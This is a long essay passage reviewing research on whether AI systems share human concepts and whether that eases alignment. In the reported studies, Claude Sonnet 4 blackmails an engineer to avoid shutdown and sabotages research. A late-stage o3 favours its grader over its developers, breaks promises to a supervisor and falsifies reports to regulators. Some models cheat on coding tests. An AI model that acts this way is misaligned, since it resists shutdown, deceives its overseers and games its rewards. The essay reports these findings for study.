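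These results are good evidence against a single, simple scale of badness that every kind of bad training shifts a model along. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models learn characters, since a person can behave badly at work and well at home, and a model may act out a character more fully in situations that resemble its training. A learned character whose influence weakens as situations become less like the training examples fits most of these results better than either a compact concept of badness or a complete change of personality.

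Good behaviour can also spread from some topics to others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned four versions of it on two safety topics, harassment and illegal acts. Each version followed a different written set of principles. Three sets came from rival ethical theories, which judge an act by duties, by its consequences or by the virtues it expresses, and the fourth told the AI to serve humanity. All four versions became safer in general, including on topics the researchers had filtered out of the training examples.

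The four sets of principles would disagree about many hard cases, such as whether to break a promise to prevent a greater harm. The improvement they share must come from the many cases where they agree. They also agree about nearly everything in the tests for emergent misalignment, such as hiring a hitman. A model could pass or fail all of these tests because it has learned which kinds of people others condemn, and it would still need some standard to decide whether to break the promise.

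## Would more capable AI systems keep human concepts?

Most models in these comparisons are small or several generations old. A much more capable AI might keep the concepts it learned from human writing, or it might find better ones and stop using ours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects that more capable AI systems won't share human concepts. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he wrote that an AI's thoughts aren't built from the concepts people use, and called it "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that even someone who could see what the numbers inside GPT-3 represent would probably find nothing that translated well into human thinking.

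In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that most of the difference between their views on AI comes from Yudkowsky's belief that AI systems won't share human concepts. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. An AI then couldn't reliably follow our instructions, because its concepts couldn't faithfully represent what the instructions mean. If it cared about "humans", it would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that fitted that version and used fewer resources.

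Wentworth admits that this story is oversimplified. He thinks the more realistic worry is that human concepts translate into the AI's ontology only as very long descriptions. A 20-bit description picks out one of about a million possibilities, while a 1,000-bit description picks out one of about 10^301, so anyone trying to give the AI a human concept would have to be far more precise.

### Electrons and effort

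Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than his 2022 list. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, which depend on how the mind using them works.

Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand", which people judge partly by how much effort something takes. An AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them, or only by whether it can predict them. Yudkowsky concedes that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart anyway. He is more worried about human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), which he considers heavily reflective.

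He also guesses that they disagree more about whether machine learning could reliably aim an AI at the right concept, even if the AI contained it. He doubts that it could. Wentworth replies that he doubts it too, and that his hopes rest mostly on other methods. If both describe their own views accurately, they disagree less about electrons or training than about whether the concepts behind human values are too reflective for an AI to share.

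A concept can depend on human minds without being hard for other minds to learn. One commenter points out that we could probably work out what an intelligent alien species finds easy to understand, even if we found different things easy. Another argues that an AI would learn even the values people fail to live up to, because those values help predict what people say and do. Similarly, someone predicting students' mistakes in a maths test does better if they know the correct answers.

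This is a good reply to the worry that AI systems will learn only how people actually behave. But it works best if there is a correct answer, or at least a limited range of correct answers. A third commenter doubts that people's ideals are coherent enough for there to be a correct answer.

### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

Wentworth illustrates the pessimistic view with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of modern particle physics. Its model includes every person, but the AI never uses the concept of a person to think. To instruct it in its own terms, someone would have to describe what they want at the level of quantum fields.

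Such an AI could still pass an exam by predicting how the examiner, as a physical system, would react to each possible answer, then giving the answer that led to the highest mark. One participant in the discussion asks why the missing concept would then matter, since an AI asked to run a company in a way people would accept could predict what people would say about each plan. Wentworth replies that the AI's goal would still be expressed in its own ontology, so what it counted as "the company" or "accepting" might differ from what people meant in unfamiliar situations.

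Another participant explains how this could happen. Suppose developers reward the AI whenever its answers match a philosopher's judgements. The AI could succeed by tracking the philosopher's beliefs, the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher sits, or the state of the computer memory that holds the philosopher's books. All three give the same answers during training. If the philosopher then leaves the room, an AI that tracks the sound waves will keep following whatever sounds occur in that spot.

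An AI with a simple variable for "what the philosopher believes" would be more likely to learn the intended rule. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect an AI to have such a variable.

A sceptic in the discussion thinks such a failure would soon become obvious, because the AI would do badly on new data and its developers would want to fix it. That would work only where someone can check the answers, which nobody could do if the AI had to act on what a person would have said about a situation nobody was there to judge.

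Like the molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest, this AI could predict well without human concepts, but nobody could build it. A full quantum description of just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real AI therefore has to summarise, and the more serious worry is that its summaries will differ from ours.

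### Bigger minds and better summaries

Human concepts have to fit into human brains. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, while a language model can work with a small book at once. The summary that works best for people may therefore be a poor one for a system that can hold thousands of items.

Nineteenth-century doctors often diagnosed "dropsy", a swelling caused by fluid. Today's doctors trace the same swelling to failing hearts, kidneys or livers, and can predict much more about a patient without the older category. An AI that understood the body in far greater detail might find many of today's diagnoses just as crude.

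Another commenter expects powerful AI systems to arrive at similar world models, all of them unlike ours, which would make the convergence claim true but the human-compatibility claim false. These systems would still understand people, much as an adult can understand a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because it is full of Evil people. The adult can follow the child's reasoning but wouldn't use it to make plans.

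*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether more capable AI systems keep human concepts depends on the kind of concept. It starts from a chart by the researcher Chris Olah, in which AI systems' concepts become easier for people to understand as the systems approach human ability, then harder again beyond it. The essay argues that this later decline probably doesn't apply to everyday things like dogs and tables. People's concept of a dog has changed little since the ancient Greeks, and there may be no better way to recognise one than by the features people already use. But the essay predicts new concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own, as they have replaced much of ancient Greek physics. It also predicts that AI systems will invent specialised concepts for their own activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

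Noise limits how much a bigger mind can gain. In the pinball example, even measuring the ball a million times more precisely would let a player predict fewer than nine extra bounces. Beyond that, any mind of a realistic size has to rely on the few quantities that remain predictable. Wentworth guesses that locality matters most. He would expect many similar high-level concepts even in a universe with very different physics, as long as cause and effect were local in the same way.

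But some of the detail that people leave out of their concepts survives noise. A human genome has about three billion letters, and cells copy them with very few errors. A library can preserve every word of its books for centuries. Nobody can keep all of this detail in mind, but a more capable AI system might be able to use it. The argument from noise is therefore strong for gases and much weaker for living things and societies, which store a lot of detail reliably.

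The argument from capacity is also incomplete, because having room for new concepts isn't a reason to drop the old ones. An engineer who knows quantum mechanics still uses Newton's laws to work out where a cannonball will land, because the calculation is much simpler. And if "tree" is a natural latent, any richer model that fully explains the same connections must still contain that information, though perhaps in a form that is hard to read. Greater capacity mainly threatens concepts that were never very good summaries, such as "dropsy", and nobody knows whether "fairness" is one of them.

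### Sharks, dolphins and squid

A post from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes a position between Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's. It compares concepts to animal bodies. Sharks, dolphins and extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors, but they look alike because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, partly because squid have no backbone. The shark's shape is a good solution to a widespread problem, but only for animals that already have a certain kind of body.

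On this view, minds arrive at similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Some pressures apply to almost every mind, such as the need to limit computation, which favours short descriptions. According to the post, visiting aliens would therefore probably have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects, and of containers and tools too if they live at our scale. They would probably have the concepts "money" and "promise" only if they had studied people or learned from human data.

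Wentworth's hypothesis also allows for differences in environment and capability. The main disagreement is about what the existing evidence shows. The post accepts that AI systems often converge, but argues that this may be because the systems learn in similar ways rather than because of how the world is structured. If so, they could stop converging when the architecture or training changes.

A commenter finds the distinction between convergent and natural concepts unclear, since the pressures to predict well and to save resources are nearly universal. If those two pressures are enough to produce a concept, the distinction may make little practical difference. It matters for concepts that also depend on something else, such as a particular kind of body, brain or training.

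The post applies this to Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model that some people think acquired a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, more capable systems should keep it. If it is the product of one narrow kind of training, it might match the human concept in nearly every ordinary case but differ when an AI pursues it hard. The post's author doesn't know which is true.

### Apples that look like toasters

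The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that label pictures. A classifier may recognise apples almost as reliably as people do. But adding a pattern that people barely notice to a picture of an apple can make the classifier confidently label the picture a toaster.

A simplified calculation shows why such small changes can work. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the network's "toaster" score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Changing every number slightly at random has little effect, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total effect is about √150,000 (nearly 400) times larger. Such a pattern wouldn't occur by chance in an ordinary photograph, so testing the classifier on ordinary photographs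 wouldn't reveal the problem.

The classifier's concept of an apple therefore matches ours on ordinary photographs but differs on pictures designed to exploit it. Even without an attacker, a program that searches for the picture the classifier rates as most apple-like can produce one very different from what a person would choose.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Fort and colleagues that reduced the difference. They gave classifiers several versions of each picture at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

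This is evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on more than the pictures a network learns from, though they need not depend on an accident of human biology. A tree looks smaller and loses detail as you walk away, so any animal or robot that moves around has a reason to recognise things at several resolutions. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could say that the original classifiers were missing this feature of the world and that the experiment added it. The result is encouraging on that reading, but it is still a warning that high accuracy on ordinary examples can hide a concept that fails on deliberately difficult ones.

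### Rewarding answers instead of imitation

Language models are first trained to predict human text, but developers are putting a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. In one common form, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that this optimises for correctness and ignores whether a solution has the structure a person would give it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, optimises for that structure and ignores correctness.

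If human text is what keeps a model's concepts human, reinforcement learning could let them drift away. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about language. They define a model's drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)).

Here P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts what people write than a perfect predictor would. The reward depends only on the probability of the correct final answer. The model's reasoning can therefore change into almost anything without losing reward, as long as the answer is correct, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this drift has no upper limit. Supervised fine-tuning limits the drift by tying the model to a fixed set of examples.

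They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that the most capable models have to give up human language, let alone human concepts, because the measure of drift also counts being right more often than people. Suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time. A model that gives the right answer with 99.9% probability has drifted by at least 1.3 bits, and one that reaches 99.9999% has drifted by at least 3.3 bits, even if both write in ordinary English.

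The experiments are more worrying. Sullivan and Koller found more drift under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when a task required behaviour that the original model couldn't produce. Training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also drifted in different ways. In one example, a small model's reasoning about a dog-grooming bill confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming, so the meaning of its words had shifted along with the style. Similar drift in concepts would count against convergence, but a model can write about trees in strange language and still have an ordinary concept of a tree.

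### Have the concepts moved?

A few studies look at concepts more directly. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and coding. Before and after training, they measured how well each model separated examples of seven concepts, including refusal, flattery and power-seeking, from contrasting examples. If μ₊ is the average internal activity for examples of a concept and μ₋ the average for the contrasting ones, their measure is

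‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training ÷ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

A value below 1 means that the two groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the separation for several concepts, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. Scores on behavioural tests of safety, honesty and similar qualities also changed more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 after reinforcement learning.

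Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't automatically damage a model's concepts, and can disturb them less than imitation does. However, Elcock and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with people. Their ratio would also not detect a change in a concept's direction if the separation stayed the same. Their version of reinforcement learning penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which may be much of the reason it changed so little. Much longer training with a weaker penalty might give a different result.

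Comparisons with people give mixed results. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, then compared the pattern of their answers with human judgements. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a human-like pattern, including for words about emotions. For the few models with versions saved at each training stage, supervised fine-tuning and training on people's preferences brought the models closer to people, while reinforcement learning on correct answers had less effect. Greater capability didn't guarantee a closer match, as some open models with much lower benchmark scores than GPT-5.4 matched people better.

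Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a change in the opposite direction. They collected 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, then measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people chose. Models trained only to predict text predicted these choices better than versions given almost any kind of further training. The gap was largest for reasoning models, though still small at 0.14 standard deviations. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the underlying text predictors improved.

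The two studies required different things of the models, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Studdiford and colleagues had models answer questions in a set format, and training to follow instructions helps with that whether or not it changes any concepts. Binz and colleagues tested how well models predicted human behaviour, including mistakes. A model that has learned to reason correctly may give too little probability to a common error even if it understands every concept in the question. Binz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on human responses made it better at predicting people in new experiments, so training after the first stage doesn't have to make models less human-like.

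*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests another way for concepts to survive while behaviour changes. It found that, from the middle layers onward, later training affected the positions after a text rather than the representation of the text itself. The models still represented what they had read in much the same way, but used it differently when they answered. If this holds more widely, many of the changes in behaviour that researchers measure may not be changes in concepts.

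None of these studies compared a frontier model's concepts with people's at each stage of a long period of reinforcement learning. That comparison is the most important evidence missing from the argument. There is fairly good evidence that this training can make a model's language stranger, but little evidence about whether it makes the model's concepts stranger too.

### Asking a model what its concepts mean

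If AI systems develop unfamiliar concepts, people might still be able to learn them, as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words to do so. They reject the idea that larger models will naturally share all our concepts. The gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen as machines overtake us. They also warn that familiar labels can mislead. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to cheerful reviews may call it "sentiment" and stop looking for how it differs from the human concept.

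Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues turned this into a method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. Each training example contains a question, a request for an answer of the kind the new word describes, and an example answer. These answers all share some property, such as being one sentence long. Training continues until using the word reliably produces answers with that property.

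The researchers then ask the model what the word means, and test its explanation by using it in place of the word to see whether it has the same effect. Across seven simple properties, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. The model's long descriptions of the words moved it 83% of the way, although it had never seen a description of their intended meaning.

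Gemma, a small Google model, gave "lack" as one synonym for a word it had learned for one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it leads both models to answer briefly but doesn't mean "brief" to people.

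This is a small, clear case of two AI systems agreeing with each other and not with us, although models from the same company may have similar training. The concept is ordinary, and only the word for it is strange. Most of the other concepts in the study were also familiar to people, so the method hasn't yet been tested much on unfamiliar ones. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the work, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

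The check also tests only whether an explanation works on a model, not whether a person understands it. This weakness would matter more with unfamiliar concepts. The explanation "lack" passes the check, but a person who relied on it would misunderstand what the model had learned. A better check would test whether people given the explanation could predict what the model does next.

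## If the concepts are shared, is it easier to give an AI the right goal?

An AI can have an excellent concept of human happiness without pursuing it. Developers usually shape what a model pursues by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The reward is always a measurable proxy for what people want. For example, a rater might prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Shared concepts could make this training work better than one would expect from an imperfect reward, though Wentworth thinks they probably won't.

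### A proxy for a proxy

The second half of *Alignment By Default* assumes that a model trained only to predict its data already has a simple embedding of human values. Developers then train the model on ratings of what people want, which contain systematic mistakes and random noise. The model's concept of human values predicts these ratings fairly well, so an easy way for it to score well is to adopt that concept as its goal, using it as what Wentworth calls "a proxy for our proxy".

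With shared concepts, a model has less to learn from the ratings. A yes-or-no rating supplies at most one bit of information, so it takes at least 1,000 ratings to pick out a concept that needs a 1,000-bit description, but perhaps only 20 if the model already has a short description of it. Shared concepts could also reduce how much training for other tasks has to specify. People who ask for a cheap holiday don't usually add that they want it to be safe, but a model with a concept of human values could infer this.

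For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point to human values, but too poor for the model to work out how the raters decide. If it can work that out, it will score higher by predicting their ratings, mistakes included. Wentworth warns that there may be no ratings that meet both conditions.

A toy calculation shows what the window depends on. Suppose human values and the raters' opinions differ on 1% of examples, and 10% of ratings are random mistakes. Suppose also that the model's concept of human values is ten bits simpler than its concept of the raters' opinions, which gives starting odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of human values. Each example on which the two concepts differ shifts the odds towards the raters' opinions by a factor of about six, on average. It takes four such examples, or about 400 ratings, to cancel the starting odds. Picking out human values from a million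 unrelated concepts takes about 20 bits. Because of the mistakes, each rating supplies only about half a bit, so the model needs about 40 ratings. The window therefore runs from about 40 ratings to about 400.

If 40% of the ratings were slips, both ends of the window would be about 20 times higher. The upper end would still be only about 8,500 ratings, very few by the standards of modern training, so noise alone doesn't help much. A wider window would require a bigger head start or raters whose opinions rarely differ from human values. Real training doesn't weigh hypotheses this neatly, but the same problem arises.

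Wentworth expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this selects for AIs that look good to developers, which is the proxy problem again. He considers deception the most likely way for the plan to fail. This could happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, because developers may keep an AI that only appears to do what people want.

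He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the model has a simple embedding of human values, which he considers 70% likely. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he puts the whole path at about 10%. He halves that figure for the long term, because people would have to rely on the AI to align its more powerful successors without being sure that it was aligned itself.

If the path did work, though, Wentworth thinks it would produce a better result than many of the more elaborate methods could. The AI would be pursuing an essentially correct model of human values, so it could design its successor without passing on a distorted goal. An AI that only tries to look good would probably design a successor that is even better at looking good.

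### Why the raters' opinions are the easier target

Wentworth's low estimate comes mainly from an objection that also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. A model that predicts people well will have many value concepts, probably including separate ones for what voters, philosophers and paid raters say about values. Since raters produce the ratings, one of these concepts is likely to fit the ratings better than human values do. Wentworth therefore expects the plan to fail even if the hypothesis is true.

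One suggested remedy is to find the model's concepts of what people say and temporarily remove them, so that human values become the best remaining fit. These concepts might be easier to identify than human values because researchers can check them against what people say. But the person who suggested this doubted it would work, and a model that needs to predict people could relearn the missing concepts during training.

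Better ratings would help with some of the mistakes, but they would also make the rating process easier to learn. The best case is a rating process that matches human values so closely that it hardly matters which of the two the model pursues. That would require raters who can't be fooled, even by an AI that understands the subject much better than they do.

### A model that sides with its grader

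Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. They studied four stages from one training run of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

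A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to help people, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. For another copy, they swapped the two preferences. If f is the use of double quotation marks, the basic measure is

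gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when leadership prefers f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The researchers used log-odds instead of plain rates in the tests of coding style because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The two parties have to disagree because the model may otherwise assume that they want the same thing. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that European law favored a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

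The main experiment covered three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. With six pairs of parties and two versions of each disagreement, the experiment needed 36 fine-tuned copies of the model at every stage. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against each of the other three as training went on, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

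The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
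| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary test might have made it look very honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models with known aims. It usually identified which party they had trained a model to please, but often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was only 15 points, up from 2 for the original.

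The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later stages of o3 had absorbed the invented documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend. But they studied only one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so other runs could turn out differently.

The results fit Wentworth's expectation that training will favour the rating process, but they don't directly test his window, because the run wasn't an attempt to teach human values with noisy ratings. The early model was less sensitive to the grader, but it didn't have the right goal, since it still broke many promises. The study does show that more training can move a model towards its grader even when the model has learned that its developers want something else.

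Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the developer and the grader, which decides the model's reward, as "natural abstractions" that any capable model has good reason to represent. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against this representation, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. If the grader is a natural abstraction, shared concepts make it easier for a model to learn the wrong goal, such as satisfying the grader, as well as the right one.

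Training on varied tasks also favors the wrong goal, "do whatever the grader rewards." A rule such as "make the tests pass" works for programming but is useless for writing a letter, while doing what the grader rewards works for both. Adding more kinds of tasks may not remove this goal, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks on all of them.

### Learning values from fewer mistakes

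Some evidence suggests that human-like concepts help AI systems learn values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy. The robot should learn to avoid stealing candy and other acts that people consider similar. If it represents stealing candy mainly as a way of moving small objects, it will learn the wrong lesson.

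They prove a simple version of this. Suppose a robot has feedback on two acts, with moral scores y₀ and y₁, and has to estimate the score of a new act. If the new act is equally similar to both, the estimate is

c(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + p),

where c is the similarity between the new act and each old one, and p is the similarity between the two old acts. Say the old acts score −2 and −1, and p is 0.5. If people would set c at 0.6, the estimate is −1.2. A robot that sets c at 0.1 gets −0.2, so it considers the new act almost harmless and may well try it.

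Wynn and colleagues then had simulated agents choose repeatedly among described actions and learn from people's judgements of them. Each agent had a fixed set of similarities between actions, taken from people or a language model. The more human-like these similarities, the faster the agents learned, the fewer harmful actions they took while learning, and the better they judged new actions. The results held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

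The reward in these experiments was the human judgement, so they couldn't test whether an agent would learn human values rather than the raters' opinions. Representing similarity as humans do should help an agent learn either one. The study is good evidence that shared concepts help an AI learn more from the same feedback, but not that they make it follow the values behind that feedback. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful "although not sufficient".

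### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

The best evidence that training can draw on concepts a large model already has comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers tried to correct the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, this older model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

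Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples worked just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In these, the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, but faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on temptations.

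So few conversations can't have taught the model how to behave in every situation. It must have used something it had already learned to connect giving users good advice with behaving well itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

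Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on both reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

This gives some support to the idea that a little training can draw on a much larger stock of concepts. But the method is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's plan. The researchers gave the model carefully written explanations of the values they wanted, rather than relying on noisy ratings to point to human values. The model may also have learned to play a particular character, as some of the work on emergent misalignment suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

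A good score on these tests also can't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that pursues approval has a strong incentive to do well on tests of ethics. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

In related experiments, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values because of their earlier training. This helps developers who know which values they want to teach, but it is evidence against the hope that examples will lead every model to the same human values.

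OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success from training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. One possible reason for the conflict with Anthropic's result is that Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's taught reasoning. The two companies also used different documents and models.

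Anthropic has since become more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success with ethical advice may therefore be an exception. Such narrow results would be surprising if a model had one concept of human values and training could easily make that concept its goal.

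### Retargeting the search

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is finding the embedding of human values inside a model. If researchers could find it, they might not need ratings. In a later proposal, known as retargeting the search, he suggests locating the right concept in the AI and the part that makes plans, then connecting the two. The concept could be human values or something more modest, such as what the user intends.

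The proposal assumes that the planner is general-purpose, like the route finder in a navigation app, which can find a route to any address. If an AI plans this way, researchers could change its goal while keeping its abilities. They would avoid the window altogether, because the AI would never have to infer its goal from ratings. Wentworth and Yudkowsky both doubt that training can reliably aim an AI at a chosen concept, and this approach wouldn't rely on training to do that.

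However, shared concepts don't imply that an AI has such a planner. A chess program such as Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies heavily on rules of thumb about which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, it would still search, but badly, because its tables of perfect endgame play and most of those rules would be useless.

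Critics expect advanced AI systems to be more like Stockfish than like a navigation app. No computer can compare 10^100 plans, so an AI has to rely on rules of thumb to find a few promising ones, and those rules may have the old goal built in. Wentworth replies that a capable AI faces too many new problems to have a separate rule for each. It would need to work out new subgoals and rules of thumb as it went along, and that process should work for a new goal too.

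Even with a suitable planner, researchers would need much better tools than they have now. They can make a model more curious or more malicious by adding a direction to its network's activity, but replacing the goal of everything it plans is much harder. An AI's own intentions may be especially hard to find, because researchers can't identify them just by showing the AI pictures or text and seeing which parts of the network respond. The replacement may also be hard to time. Early in training, the AI may not have learned the right concept, and by the time it has, it may be capable enough to be dangerous. Its concepts may also change as it learns, so researchers might have to repeat the process.

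Researchers would also face a version of the problem with ratings. "What is good for people" and "what people say is good" match in nearly every example that anyone can check, so researchers could easily connect the planner to the wrong one. To tell the two concepts apart, they would need cases where people are mistaken about what is good for them, and a way to know that those people are mistaken.

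Finally, the concept has to stay accurate when an AI uses it as a goal. A model may reliably recognise good outcomes in ordinary situations and still be wrong about strange ones, like the image classifiers that mistake an altered apple for a toaster. Suppose its concept of human values wrongly gives a very high score to one plan in 100,000. Researchers who check 1,000 random plans have about a 1% chance of seeing such a mistake. A planner that considers ten million plans will find about 100 of these wrongly scored ones, and if they score higher than every good plan, it will choose one.
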